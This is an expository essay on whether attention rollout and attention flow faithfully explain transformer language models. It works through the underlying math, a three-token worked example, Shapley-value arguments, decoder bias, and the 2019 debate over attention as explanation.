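# Whether attention rollout and related methods explain the reasoning of language models

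## Background: attention, layers and what an explanation must do

Attention rollout is a method for estimating how much each piece of an input text contributes to the output of a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) introduced it in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, along with a related method called attention flow. Both methods take the attention weights that a transformer computes as it processes text and trace them back from the output to the input. This gives each word a score, which people often display as shading over the text. Whether the shading explains why the model answered as it did depends on what the weights do inside the network and on what an explanation must do.

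### How a transformer layer works

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it looks up a list of numbers, or vector, called an embedding, which it learned during training. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first transformer, whose basic version used embeddings of 512 numbers and added to each a second vector that encodes the token's position. The model then keeps one vector for every position and updates all of them in each layer. The first transformer had stacks of six layers, and GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers.

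Each layer has two parts, an attention block and a feed-forward block. Only the attention block moves information from one position to another.

An attention layer multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To update a position, it computes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position in view (multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results). It divides each dot product by the square root of the number of entries in the key, which keeps the scores from growing too large. The softmax function then turns the scores into shares, called attention weights, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which become shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The layer uses these weights to take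 a weighted average of the values, so the position being updated receives 67% of the first token's value vector, 24% of the second's and 9% of the third's.

A layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. Vaswani and colleagues used eight per layer. The weights of one head form a table with one row per receiving token, and each row sums to 1. Averaging these tables over the heads gives a single attention matrix for the layer. Each head's weighted average passes through a learned output matrix before it goes back into the main vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stressed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that a head therefore does two separable things. Its attention weights determine which positions information comes from, while its value and output matrices determine what information moves and in what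 form it arrives. An attention map doesn't show what the value and output matrices do.

The layer does not overwrite the old vector with what the heads deliver. It adds the two together, and this addition is the residual connection. The feed-forward block comes next. It takes each position's vector on its own, expands it (to 2,048 numbers in the 2017 design), sets the negative entries to zero, shrinks it back to its old length, and again adds the result to what was there before. Leaving aside some rescaling, a whole layer amounts to this:

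new vector = old vector + outputs of all heads + output of the feed-forward block

Since every layer only adds to the vector, its value at any point is the original embedding plus everything earlier layers have added at that position. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream.

The design has changed little, and mostly in its details. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) still describes a layer with the same three-part sum. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that early transformers rescaled the vectors to a standard size after each block, while modern ones do it before. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses the modern order and a newer, gated kind of feed-forward block.

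Models that generate text from left to right use a causal mask, which matters a great deal for rollout. The mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero, so the model cannot use tokens that come later. The first token can attend only to itself, the second to two positions, and the hundredth to a hundred. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) states that the vector at a position therefore depends only on the token there and the tokens before it. BERT, a Google model that much of the early work on attention examined, has no causal mask, so every token can attend to every other.

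After the last layer of a causal model, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

### Why a weight in layer 20 does not point to a word

An attention map of the first layer is easy to read because each vector still represents a single token, so a weight of 0.4 on the third position is a weight on the third token. From the second layer on, a weight on a position no longer refers to a single token, because each position holds its own embedding plus whatever the first layer's heads added.

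Abnar and Zuidema use the example "the key to the cabinets", where the model has to predict whether the upcoming verb is singular or plural. A head in layer 1 might move information about "key" to the position of the second "the". If "cabinets" then gives that "the" a weight of 0.5 in layer 2, the attention map shows a strong link to an article, but the link may mainly carry the fact that the subject is singular. By layer 20, the vectors have been through nineteen layers of this mixing. A weight there is the share given to the vector at some position, and the input word at that position is only one of the things that vector contains.

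In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) used gradients to estimate how much of each position's vector in 12-layer BERT came from the position's own token. Across 21,723 tokens, the median share was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other token contributed more than the position's own at 30% of positions.

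In the same study, Brunner and colleagues also found evidence pointing the other way. With a simple learned mapping, they could still recover the right input token from 93% of the vectors in the last layer, which gives some support to labeling the columns of an attention map with words. But the test only required picking the right token from those in the same input, 58 on average, and a vector can apparently pass it even when nearly nine tenths of its content comes from elsewhere.

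The mixing does not seem to be peculiar to BERT, which is an old model and has no causal mask. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in causal language models two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last position, unless someone engineers the parameters to make them collide. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models without finding a collision. Every position is the last position of the text up to that point, so each vector in the final layer contains information about the whole text before it. The theorem does not establish how much any one word affects the vector, or whether the model uses that information.

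Experiments on different kinds of token help show where models store context. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of each model to reconstruct the preceding text from one token's vectors. In the OPT, Phi and Llama families, this worked best from punctuation marks and determiners such as "the", and worst from nouns. In another experiment, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, delete from test questions only the function words and punctuation it judged unnecessary to the meaning. With these deleted, the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, fell from 43.0% to 40.3%. The drop is modest, and some of it may come from the unusual look of the shortened text.

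In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) intervened on punctuation tokens and found them both necessary and sufficient for preserving performance in several layers of GPT-2, much less so in DeepSeek, and not at all in Gemma. So a high attention weight on a comma in a late layer is hard to interpret on its own. The comma may hold a summary of the clause before it, or it may be an attention sink, a token that receives much attention whatever its meaning.

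Abnar and Zuidema encountered the problem in their own six-layer model, where the attention weights above the third layer were almost uniform and showed no interpretable pattern. Weights in later layers apply to mixtures of information from different tokens, so they developed rollout to estimate what went into those mixtures.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and measured influence

An explanation that scores every input token can be judged on its plausibility and its faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the definitions that most later work follows. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. A convincing explanation of a wrong answer is still plausible, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) makes clear. Sun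 (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds a third quality, utility, which is whether the explanation helps users do what they set out to do.

An attention map can convince people and still misrepresent what the model relies on. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) produced attention maps that convinced people that a model ignored gender words when it relied on them.

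Shading over a text invites this kind of mistake even when nobody intends to deceive. Readers already know which words ought to matter, so shading on "key" in the phrase about the cabinets looks right to them. But it looks right because it matches their own grasp of English grammar, which is not evidence about the model. Written explanations have the same weakness. *State over Tokens* (2025) observes that the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer can lay out a valid path to the solution without being the computation that produced it. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues on similar grounds that a model that writes a convincing rationale should be credited only with generating rationales.

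Faithfulness therefore needs a test that does not depend on what people find convincing. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, break faithfulness into two conditions. The scores must predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model or its input, and the intervention must be of a kind that training prepared the model for. For input tokens, researchers mostly use one of two measures.

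Blank-out replaces one input token with a neutral one and measures the change in the output. Abnar and Zuidema went through each sentence token by token, put in a placeholder for an unknown word, and recorded how far the probability of the correct answer moved. If the model gives "singular" a probability of 0.95 for the full phrase and 0.55 once the placeholder stands where "key" was, then "key" scores 0.40. In symbols, with f for the model's output on the answer in question, the score of token i is

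f(full input) − f(input with token i blanked out)

Gradient influence is the sensitivity of the output to a small change in a token's embedding. The gradient is a vector with one entry for each of the embedding's hundreds or thousands of entries. Ferrando and colleagues describe the usual practice of taking the length of this vector as the token's score. Brunner and colleagues calculated their percentages for BERT in the same way, except that they took the gradient of a vector inside the network instead of the final output, and divided each token's score by the total over all tokens.

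Blanking out a word measures the effect of a large change to the input, while a gradient measures the effect of a vanishingly small one. Both methods are imperfect, because a placeholder can create an input unlike anything in the training data, and a gradient can be close to zero for a token whose removal would change the answer. But neither method takes its scores directly from the attention weights, so it is informative if attention-based scores agree with them.

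### The argument in four premises

The claim that rollout, or any method like it, explains a model's reasoning is stronger than the one Abnar and Zuidema made. They offered their scores as a diagnostic tool for visualisation and debugging, and warned that the methods rest on "many simplifying assumptions". Anyone who points to a rollout map to show how a model reasoned seems to need all four of the following steps.

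The first premise is that an attention weight measures how much one token contributes to another. Abnar and Zuidema adopt this premise for rollout when they treat each weight as the proportion of information that passes between two positions. The premise is false if two tokens with the same weight can contribute very different amounts, for instance because one has a much longer value vector.

The second premise is that multiplying the attention matrices across layers combines these contributions correctly. If "cabinets" draws on "the", and "the" has already drawn on "key", the product of the two shares should equal the share of "cabinets" that comes from "key". The premise is false if anything the product ignores, such as the feed-forward blocks, or fixes in advance, such as the balance between old vector and new information, changes how much of each token gets through.

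Premise 3 is that the resulting scores match the tokens' measured influence on the output. This could hold even if the first two premises fail, because errors might cancel, and a user who only wants a ranking of tokens may care only about this one. It is false if the highest-scoring tokens are not generally those with the largest effect under blank-out or the largest gradient influence.

The fourth premise is that knowing which tokens had influence explains the reasoning. The other three premises do not support it, and it would need a defence even if the scores were perfect. It is false if a model could reach the same answer by two different lines of reasoning in which every token had the same influence. *PRiME* (2025), a benchmark of implied meaning in mental-health text, includes a rollout experiment in its discussion of the model MentaLLaMA. An explanation relies most on this premise in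 settings like this, where the task is to infer something that the text never states.

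## How rollout and flow combine attention across layers

Abnar and Zuidema's rollout and flow methods both treat a transformer as a layered graph. Every token has one node at the input and another after each layer. Each node is connected to the nodes one layer below that its position can attend to, and the edge weights come from the attention matrix. Many routes connect an output position to a given input token, and the two methods differ in how they combine those routes. The second premise of the argument, that multiplying attention matrices combines contributions correctly, depends on whether combining routes this way resembles what the network does.

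### Rollout as a product of matrices

Rollout and flow first average the heads in each layer, which gives one attention matrix A per layer. Abnar and Zuidema weight all heads equally for simplicity. To study a single head, they use its own matrix in the layer of interest and combine the heads in all the layers below, because using only one head in each layer would wrongly assume that heads never exchange information.

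Next comes the residual connection. If V is the table of vectors, with one row per position, adding the attention block's output to its input gives the approximation

new V = V + AV = (A + I)V

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Each row of A + I sums to 2. Dividing by 2 brings the rows back to 1 and gives the matrix that both methods use:

Â = 0.5A + 0.5I

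The division changes no rankings, since it scales all the scores by the same factor, and *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) omits it from rollout. Giving A and I equal weight does matter, because it fixes the mixing weight, the share of a layer's update credited to attention, at one half for every token in every layer. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) compares this value with a mixing weight of 1, which ignores the residual connection, and with values measured layer by layer in pretrained models.

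The last step multiplies the matrices, from the last layer down to the first:

R = Â_L × Â_(L−1) × … × Â_1

The entry of R in row t and column s is the rollout score of input token s for output position t. With two layers, the rule for multiplying matrices gives

R(t, s) = sum over j of Â_2(t, j) × Â_1(j, s)

Each term corresponds to one path, from t to position j in layer 2 and from j to s in layer 1. With more layers the paths get longer, but the entry is still found by multiplying the edge weights along each path from t to s and adding the products. If each weight is the proportion of information that passes along an edge, the product is the proportion that passes along the whole path.

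Rollout scores are equivalent to the probabilities of a random walk that starts at the output position and goes down one layer at a time. At each layer, the walk has a one-half chance of staying at the same position. Otherwise, it picks a position with probabilities equal to the attention weights. A token's rollout score is the probability that the walk ends at that token, so the scores for one output position sum to 1.

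There are too many paths to list one by one. Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, count about 3 × 10^27 between the last token of a prompt and a token 100 positions earlier, in a 28-layer model with a causal mask. The matrix product adds them all up at once.

### Flow as a maximum-flow problem

Attention flow keeps the graph and the weights in Â but treats each weight as a capacity. The flow score of input token s for output position t is the largest amount that can travel from t to s under two rules. No edge may carry more than its capacity, and at every node other than t and s, the amount leaving must equal the amount arriving. A standard maximum-flow algorithm computes the score separately for each input token.

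A single path can carry only as much as the edge with the smallest capacity, so the minimum of the weights replaces their product. Adding up the values of the paths no longer works, because two paths may share an edge and together exceed its capacity.

Flow tends to spread credit more evenly than rollout, mainly because it limits each path to its smallest weight. Suppose two tokens each reach the output by one path of six edges, and every edge has a weight of 0.9 on one path and 0.6 on the other. Rollout multiplies the weights, so the difference compounds with each layer and the scores are 0.53 and 0.047, a ratio of more than eleven to one. Flow takes the minimum, so the scores are 0.9 and 0.6. Flow is also calculated separately for each token, so two tokens can each use the full capacity of the same edge, whereas rollout scores must sum to 1.

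Abnar and Zuidema saw this in their attention maps. Flow gave similar scores to a set of important tokens, while rollout concentrated on fewer. They thought rollout's narrower focus made sense for one example sentence but less sense for another. They describe rollout as stricter because it passes information on in exact proportions, while flow finds the most that could get through. On their small model, flow agreed somewhat better with blank-out and gradients, which they explain by saying that strict proportions don't help when the assumptions behind them are this rough.

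### An example with three tokens

This example uses a three-token text and a two-layer model with a causal mask. The table gives each layer's attention matrix averaged over the heads, then that matrix averaged with the identity matrix.

| Receiving token | Layer 1, A | Layer 1, Â | Layer 2, A | Layer 2, Â |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Token 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.75, 0 | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.3, 0.7, 0 |
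| Token 3 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.25, 0.65 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.05, 0.65 |

The last row of layer 2 could be (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), the average of two heads with weights (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6). Mixing halves this row to (0.3, 0.05, 0.15) and adds 0.5 in the token's own place, which gives (0.3, 0.05, 0.65).

The last token produces the output, so its scores are the ones of interest. For rollout, multiply the last row of Â in layer 2 by the columns of Â in layer 1:

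- Token 1: 0.3 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.25 + 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.3 + 0.0125 + 0.065 = 0.3775
- Token 2: 0.3 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.75 + 0.65 × 0.25 = 0.0375 + 0.1625 = 0.2
- Token 3: 0.3 × 0 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.4225

Without the residual connection, the same calculation uses the plain matrices A:

- Token 1: 0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.6 + 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.71
- Token 2: 0.6 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.2
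- Token 3: 0.6 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

For flow, the capacities are the entries of Â. With only two layers, no two paths to the same token share an edge, so here the maximum flow is the sum of the paths' minimums:

- Token 1: min(0.3, 1) + min(0.05, 0.25) + min(0.65, 0.1) = 0.3 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.45
- Token 2: min(0.05, 0.75) + min(0.65, 0.25) = 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30
- Token 3: min(0.65, 0.65) = 0.65

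These sum to 1.40, and dividing by that total turns them into shares.

| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Top-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 attention weights alone | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | Token 1 |
| Product without residual connections | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.09 | Token 1 |
| Rollout | 0.3775 | 0.20 | 0.4225 | Token 3 |
| Flow | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.65 | Token 3 |
| Flow as shares of the total | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.46 | Token 3 |

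Token 3 ranks last in the plain product but first under rollout. Flow ranks the tokens in the same order as rollout in this example, and its scores are no more evenly spread, because two layers are too few for the products to shrink much.

Adding the identity matrix moves token 3 to the top. Flow on the plain matrices gives 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3, the same order as the plain product. The ranking also depends on how much identity is added. Raising the mixing weight from 0.50 to 0.53 would put token 1 back on top of the rollout ranking, with 0.399 against 0.396. The numbers in this example are invented and close to the point where the ranking changes, and in many other examples so small a change would make no difference. But a rollout ranking can depend on a constant that Abnar and Zuidema set by convention, and users of the method rarely have a reason to think that one half is right for their model.

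### What the two methods cost

Abnar and Zuidema estimate that, for a model with d layers and a text of n tokens, rollout takes on the order of d·n² steps and flow d²·n⁴. The rollout estimate fits the calculation of scores for a single output position, which passes one row of numbers through d matrices with n² entries each. Calculating the full table for all positions takes about n times as long with ordinary matrix multiplication. Doubling the length of the text multiplies d·n² by 4 and d²·n⁴ by 16. With 28 layers and 200 tokens, d·n² is about 1.1 million and d²·n⁴ is about 1.25 trillion.

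Flow is also much slower than rollout in practice. On questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, Jin and colleagues needed about 0.1 milliseconds per prompt for rollout and about 73 seconds for flow, which their solver had to compute once per token. *Generalized Attention Flow* (Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, 2025) reports 0.15 seconds for rollout and 2.3 seconds for flow on one short sentence. It also lists newer maximum-flow algorithms whose running time grows almost in proportion to the number of edges, though it uses an older one. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, suggest shrinking the graph by merging layers or by joining tokens such as "predict" and "ed", which loses some detail. Chefer and colleagues left flow out of their comparison because it was so slow.

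### Flow and the Shapley value

Flow does have a theoretical result in its favor. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, linked it to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. A payoff function v gives the amount that each possible group of players would earn. Let the players join one at a time, in some order, and record how much the payoff rises when player i arrives. The Shapley value of player i is this rise averaged over all n! orders of the n players:

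φ_i = (1/n!) × sum over all orders of [v(players before i, together with i) − v(players before i)]

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four fairness conditions. The values add up to the whole payoff, a player who never changes the payoff gets nothing, players who always add the same amount get the same value, and a player's value in a combination of two games is the sum of its values in each. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky regard such conditions as axioms of faithful interpretation, so they recommend flow to people who study language models.

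In the proof, the players are the nodes of one layer, such as the input tokens. A maximum-flow algorithm runs once on the whole graph, and a group's payoff is the total flow through its members. Nodes in the same layer have no edges between them, so removing one player is assumed to leave the other players' flows unchanged. Each player then adds its own flow to the payoff, whatever order the players join the group in. A player's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over all orders, so it equals the player's flow.

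The three-token example shows two weak points in the proof. Metzger and colleagues object that nodes in one layer can still compete for capacity elsewhere in the graph. Token 1 alone can receive 0.45 and token 2 alone 0.30, but together they can receive only 0.70 rather than 0.75, because both amounts depend on the same edge, which has a capacity of 0.05. Recalculating the maximum flow for every group of tokens gives Shapley values of 0.375, 0.15 and 0.475, none of which equals the corresponding token's flow score.

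Azarkhalili and Libbrecht object that a maximum flow is usually not unique. The largest total flow from the last token to all three inputs at once is 1.0. That total can be split among the three tokens as 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65, or as 0.45, 0.25 and 0.30. Token 3 ranks highest in the first solution and token 1 in the second, and a single run of the algorithm could return either. When Azarkhalili and Libbrecht set up the same problem in two equivalent ways, the scores differed for every sentence they tried. To fix this, they add a penalty for flows close to the capacity limits, which leaves exactly one best solution.

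Metzger and colleagues repair the proof differently. They compute a separate maximum flow for each token, as in the example, and define a group's payoff as the sum of its members' scores. Each token's score is then its Shapley value. They call this correspondence trivial, and it is, because any list of numbers consists of Shapley values for the game in which a group's payoff is the sum of its members' numbers. Random scores would therefore also be Shapley values, as would rollout scores, which Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had ruled out on the assumption that the payoff is the total attention.

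I don't think a better proof would help much with faithfulness, because the payoff in all these versions is an amount of flow in the attention graph, not the probability of the model's answer.

Every row of Â sums to 1, so the total flow from a single output position to all the input tokens is exactly 1, however confident the model is. For a single position, this contradicts Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's claim that the total flow reflects the model's confidence, though they acknowledge that it does not reflect whether a prediction is correct.

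A Shapley value that used the model's actual output as its payoff would be more direct evidence of faithfulness. Computing it exactly would require running the model on every subset of the tokens, and n tokens have 2^n subsets. Sampling gives only an estimate. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky saw flow as attractive partly because it avoids this problem.

### What rollout leaves out

Rollout and flow use only the network's attention weights. For this reason, *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026), a mathematical analysis of rollout's matrix product, treats the product as a diagnostic of how attention propagates and not as a causal explanation. Most of what the two methods leave out is lost when a layer is replaced with (A + I)V.

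- Value vectors: the formula averages the vectors as they are, but a real head first multiplies them by its value matrix. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) argues that the length of the transformed vector matters as well as the weight on it.
- Output projections: a head's output matrix can enlarge some of its content and suppress the rest. Averaging the heads ignores this and treats them all as equally important.
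- Normalisation: rescaling the vectors can change the balance between a token's old content and what attention adds.
- Feed-forward blocks: these can amplify or erase what a position already holds. Rollout has no term for them, or for the second residual connection around them.
- The sign of an effect: attention weights are never negative, so rollout scores can't be either. Chefer and colleagues point out that a token can get a high score when its contributions for and against an answer should have cancelled out.
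- The answer being explained: rollout gives one set of scores per input and output position, whatever answer the user asks about.

An example that Abnar and Zuidema ran on BERT illustrates the last omission. The model had to fill in the missing pronoun in "The author talked to Sara about ___ book." Rollout gives "author" and "Sara" the same scores whether the answer is "his" or "her". If the model gives "her" a probability of 0.6 and "his" 0.4, the scores cannot show which words made each pronoun more likely. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) calls rollout a linear approximation and recommends adding gradients, which depend on the chosen answer and account for the nonlinear steps and the final classifier.

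Rollout also treats the attention matrices as fixed, although the network computes them from the input tokens. Changing one word can change where other positions attend, and so change the answer, even if little of that word's own content reaches the output. The path products don't measure this influence.

Rollout scores could still be right for a particular model. If the omitted parts happen to treat all tokens alike, they would not change the ranking. But the derivation doesn't ensure this, so the second premise needs evidence from the model itself.

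### The warning about decoders

Abnar and Zuidema analysed only models without a causal mask. In their conclusion, they warned that both methods will be biased toward early tokens in decoders, which do have one. The mask hides later tokens, so early tokens receive more attention. They advised normalising for the receptive field, the set of positions that a token can attend to, before applying either method to a decoder. Most large language models today are decoders, so the warning applies to the models that people now most want to explain.

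Jin and colleagues explain how the bias arises in flow. Under a causal mask, a path going down through the layers can only stay at the same position or move to an earlier one. Any flow from the answer position to token s must therefore leave along an edge to s or a later position. The flow can't exceed the sum of the last layer's weights on those positions. This maximum is always at least as high for an earlier token as for a later one, because the earlier token's sum includes more terms. In the three-token example, the maximums are 1.0, 0.70 and 0.65.

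With two layers, tokens 1 and 2 stay well below their ceilings, but a deep model gives the flow many more paths around a low-capacity edge. Jin and colleagues found that in a 28-layer version of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, the flow equalled the ceiling exactly, so the scores depended only on the last layer's attention. Across three Qwen3 models, flow ranked the scored tokens strictly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts. Rollout has a related drift toward the first token.

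Metzger and colleagues tried to correct for this by requiring that all tokens get the same score when all capacities are equal. Jin and colleagues derive a formula in which flow with equal capacities is proportional to the number of positions from the token to the answer, counting both ends. Dividing by that number would meet the requirement and turn the example's 0.45, 0.30 and 0.65 into 0.15, 0.15 and 0.65. It would not remove a preference that comes from the weights themselves. In GPT-2 and the dialogue model DialoGPT, Metzger and colleagues still found that the first token contributed most to the flow, whatever the text.

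## Whether an attention weight measures contribution

If attention weights don't measure how much one token contributes to another, there is little reason to expect multiplying them to give correct scores, even in a model without a causal mask. Researchers were already debating whether they do in 2019, the year before rollout appeared. Their networks had only one or two attention layers, so they could test the weights without combining them across many layers.

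### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained small models to classify film reviews, tweets, news articles and hospital records, to answer questions about short texts, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In most of their experiments, a recurrent network processed the text word by word in both directions and produced a vector for each word. A single attention layer took a weighted average of those vectors, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction. Jain and Wallace argued that if the attention weights faithfully explained the prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

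Jain and Wallace measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings match completely and around 0 if they are unrelated. The average tau between attention weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and the class. The average between attention weights and the effect of deleting a word ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. Gradients and deletion generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. They suspect that the recurrent network causes the low agreement, because each vector it passes to the attention layer may contain information from any word in the text. Vectors in the later layers of a transformer can also mix information from different words.

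For the other test, they kept the word vectors fixed and changed only the weights. They first shuffled the weights 100 times per text and recorded the median change in the output, which was often small even when one word had originally received a large weight. They then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For many texts, they found weights close to the maximum possible distance. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the model output 0.01 both times. Changing the weights did change the output for patients whom the model classified as diabetic. Jain and Wallace attribute this to a few words that almost settle the diagnosis by themselves.

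Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights show the importance of the vectors that enter the attention layer, whatever words those vectors came from. Their models sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten classes. They set one weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. In the models that attend to whole sentences, neither removing the sentence with the highest weight nor removing a random one changed the class for 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset. This may be partly because several sentences in a text can each reveal the topic.

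Serrano and Smith then removed items from the top of the ranking downward until the predicted class changed. Ranking by attention usually required fewer removals than a random order, but ranking by gradients often required fewer than attention. In every one of the 16 models with a recurrent or convolutional encoder, the number of texts on which gradients needed fewer removals was at least 1.6 times the number on which attention did. In models without an encoder, where each vector represented only a single word, attention did about as well as gradients or better. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

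Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but objected to the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had disconnected the weights from the part of the model that computes them and searched separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce such weights. In addition, the model reduces the average film review's 179 tokens to a single number, so it isn't surprising that many combinations of weights give the same result.

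Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed stricter tests. In one, they fixed all the attention weights at equal values and retrained the model. On the two news tasks, this lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. They dropped these tasks from the later tests because the tasks hardly need attention. They also trained eight models from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary with the starting point alone. The weights varied a good deal for patients without diabetes, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternative weights for that group less striking.

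They then trained a complete second model to match the first one's outputs on every text while attending to different words. On film reviews, one of these models had an F1 score of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original, and its weights differed from the original's by an average of 0.615, where the maximum is about 0.69. So very different weights can give almost the same predictions even when a trained model has to produce them. But the predictions differed more from the original's than in Jain and Wallace's search, which had made the weights seem easier to manipulate than they are.

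In their last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the attention weights to a simpler model that processes each word without its context and averages the results. The table shows this model's F1 scores.

| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
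| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the model trained to attend elsewhere | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights beat equal weights on all four tasks, so they pick out informative words. The alternative weights did worse than equal weights on both sets of film reviews, though they did as well as the original weights on the anemia task. This is good evidence that trained weights are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a word can be informative to a second model without having driven the first model's prediction.

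Part of the disagreement was about the word "explanation". Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention offers *an* explanation rather than *the* explanation, and that the existence of another explanation doesn't refute one that is merely plausible. If the explanation has to be faithful, they largely agree with Jain and Wallace that when a model can reach the same prediction with very different weights, the weights don't reveal how its inputs lead to its outputs. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) adds that a very different attention map may be another valid explanation of the same answer, and that nobody can tell without knowing what the valid explanations are. The result may also depend on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that, for question answering and inference, training a second model failed to produce different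 weights.

The correlations, which neither side disputed, matter more to rollout's first premise than the alternative weights do. In these models, attention weights did not rank words the way gradients or deletion did. But the models were small classifiers and question answerers, built mostly on recurrent networks. None was a transformer or generated text, so the results can't be assumed to hold for transformer language models. The attention computation itself also gives reasons to doubt the premise, and these apply to a transformer of any size.

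### Large weights on small value vectors

A token's contribution depends on its value vector as well as its weight. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.8 to a token with the value vector (0.03, 0.04) and 0.2 to a token with the value vector (3, 4). The contributions are

0.8 × (0.03, 0.04) = (0.024, 0.032), with a length of 0.04

0.2 × (3, 4) = (0.6, 0.8), with a length of 1

A token with a quarter of another's attention weight contributes 25 times as much to the output if its value vector is 100 times as long. An attention map would show the other token as contributing more, and rollout would carry this error into the next layer. Several later methods correct for this by including the value vectors.

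The weight of 0.8 still affects the output, because it leaves only 0.2 for the second token. If the head ignored the first token, the second would get a weight of 1 and the output would be (3, 4), about five times as long as before. A head can therefore keep its output small by giving most of its weight to a token with almost nothing to pass on, and attention sinks may serve this purpose. Deleting such a token might change the output a lot, even though almost none of the token's content reached it, if the experimenter rescales the remaining weights, as Serrano and Smith did.

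### Different weights with the same output

Brunner and colleagues proved that a head's output often doesn't determine its weights. The simplest case is a head whose value vectors have only one entry. Take three tokens with values of 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give

0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2

Weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 also give 2. The second token has the highest weight in one set and zero weight in the other, but the output is the same, so the difference doesn't affect anything later in the network. The two sets differ by a multiple of (1, −2, 1). Adding any multiple of this vector to the weights changes neither their sum nor the output, so any multiple that leaves no weight negative gives another valid set.

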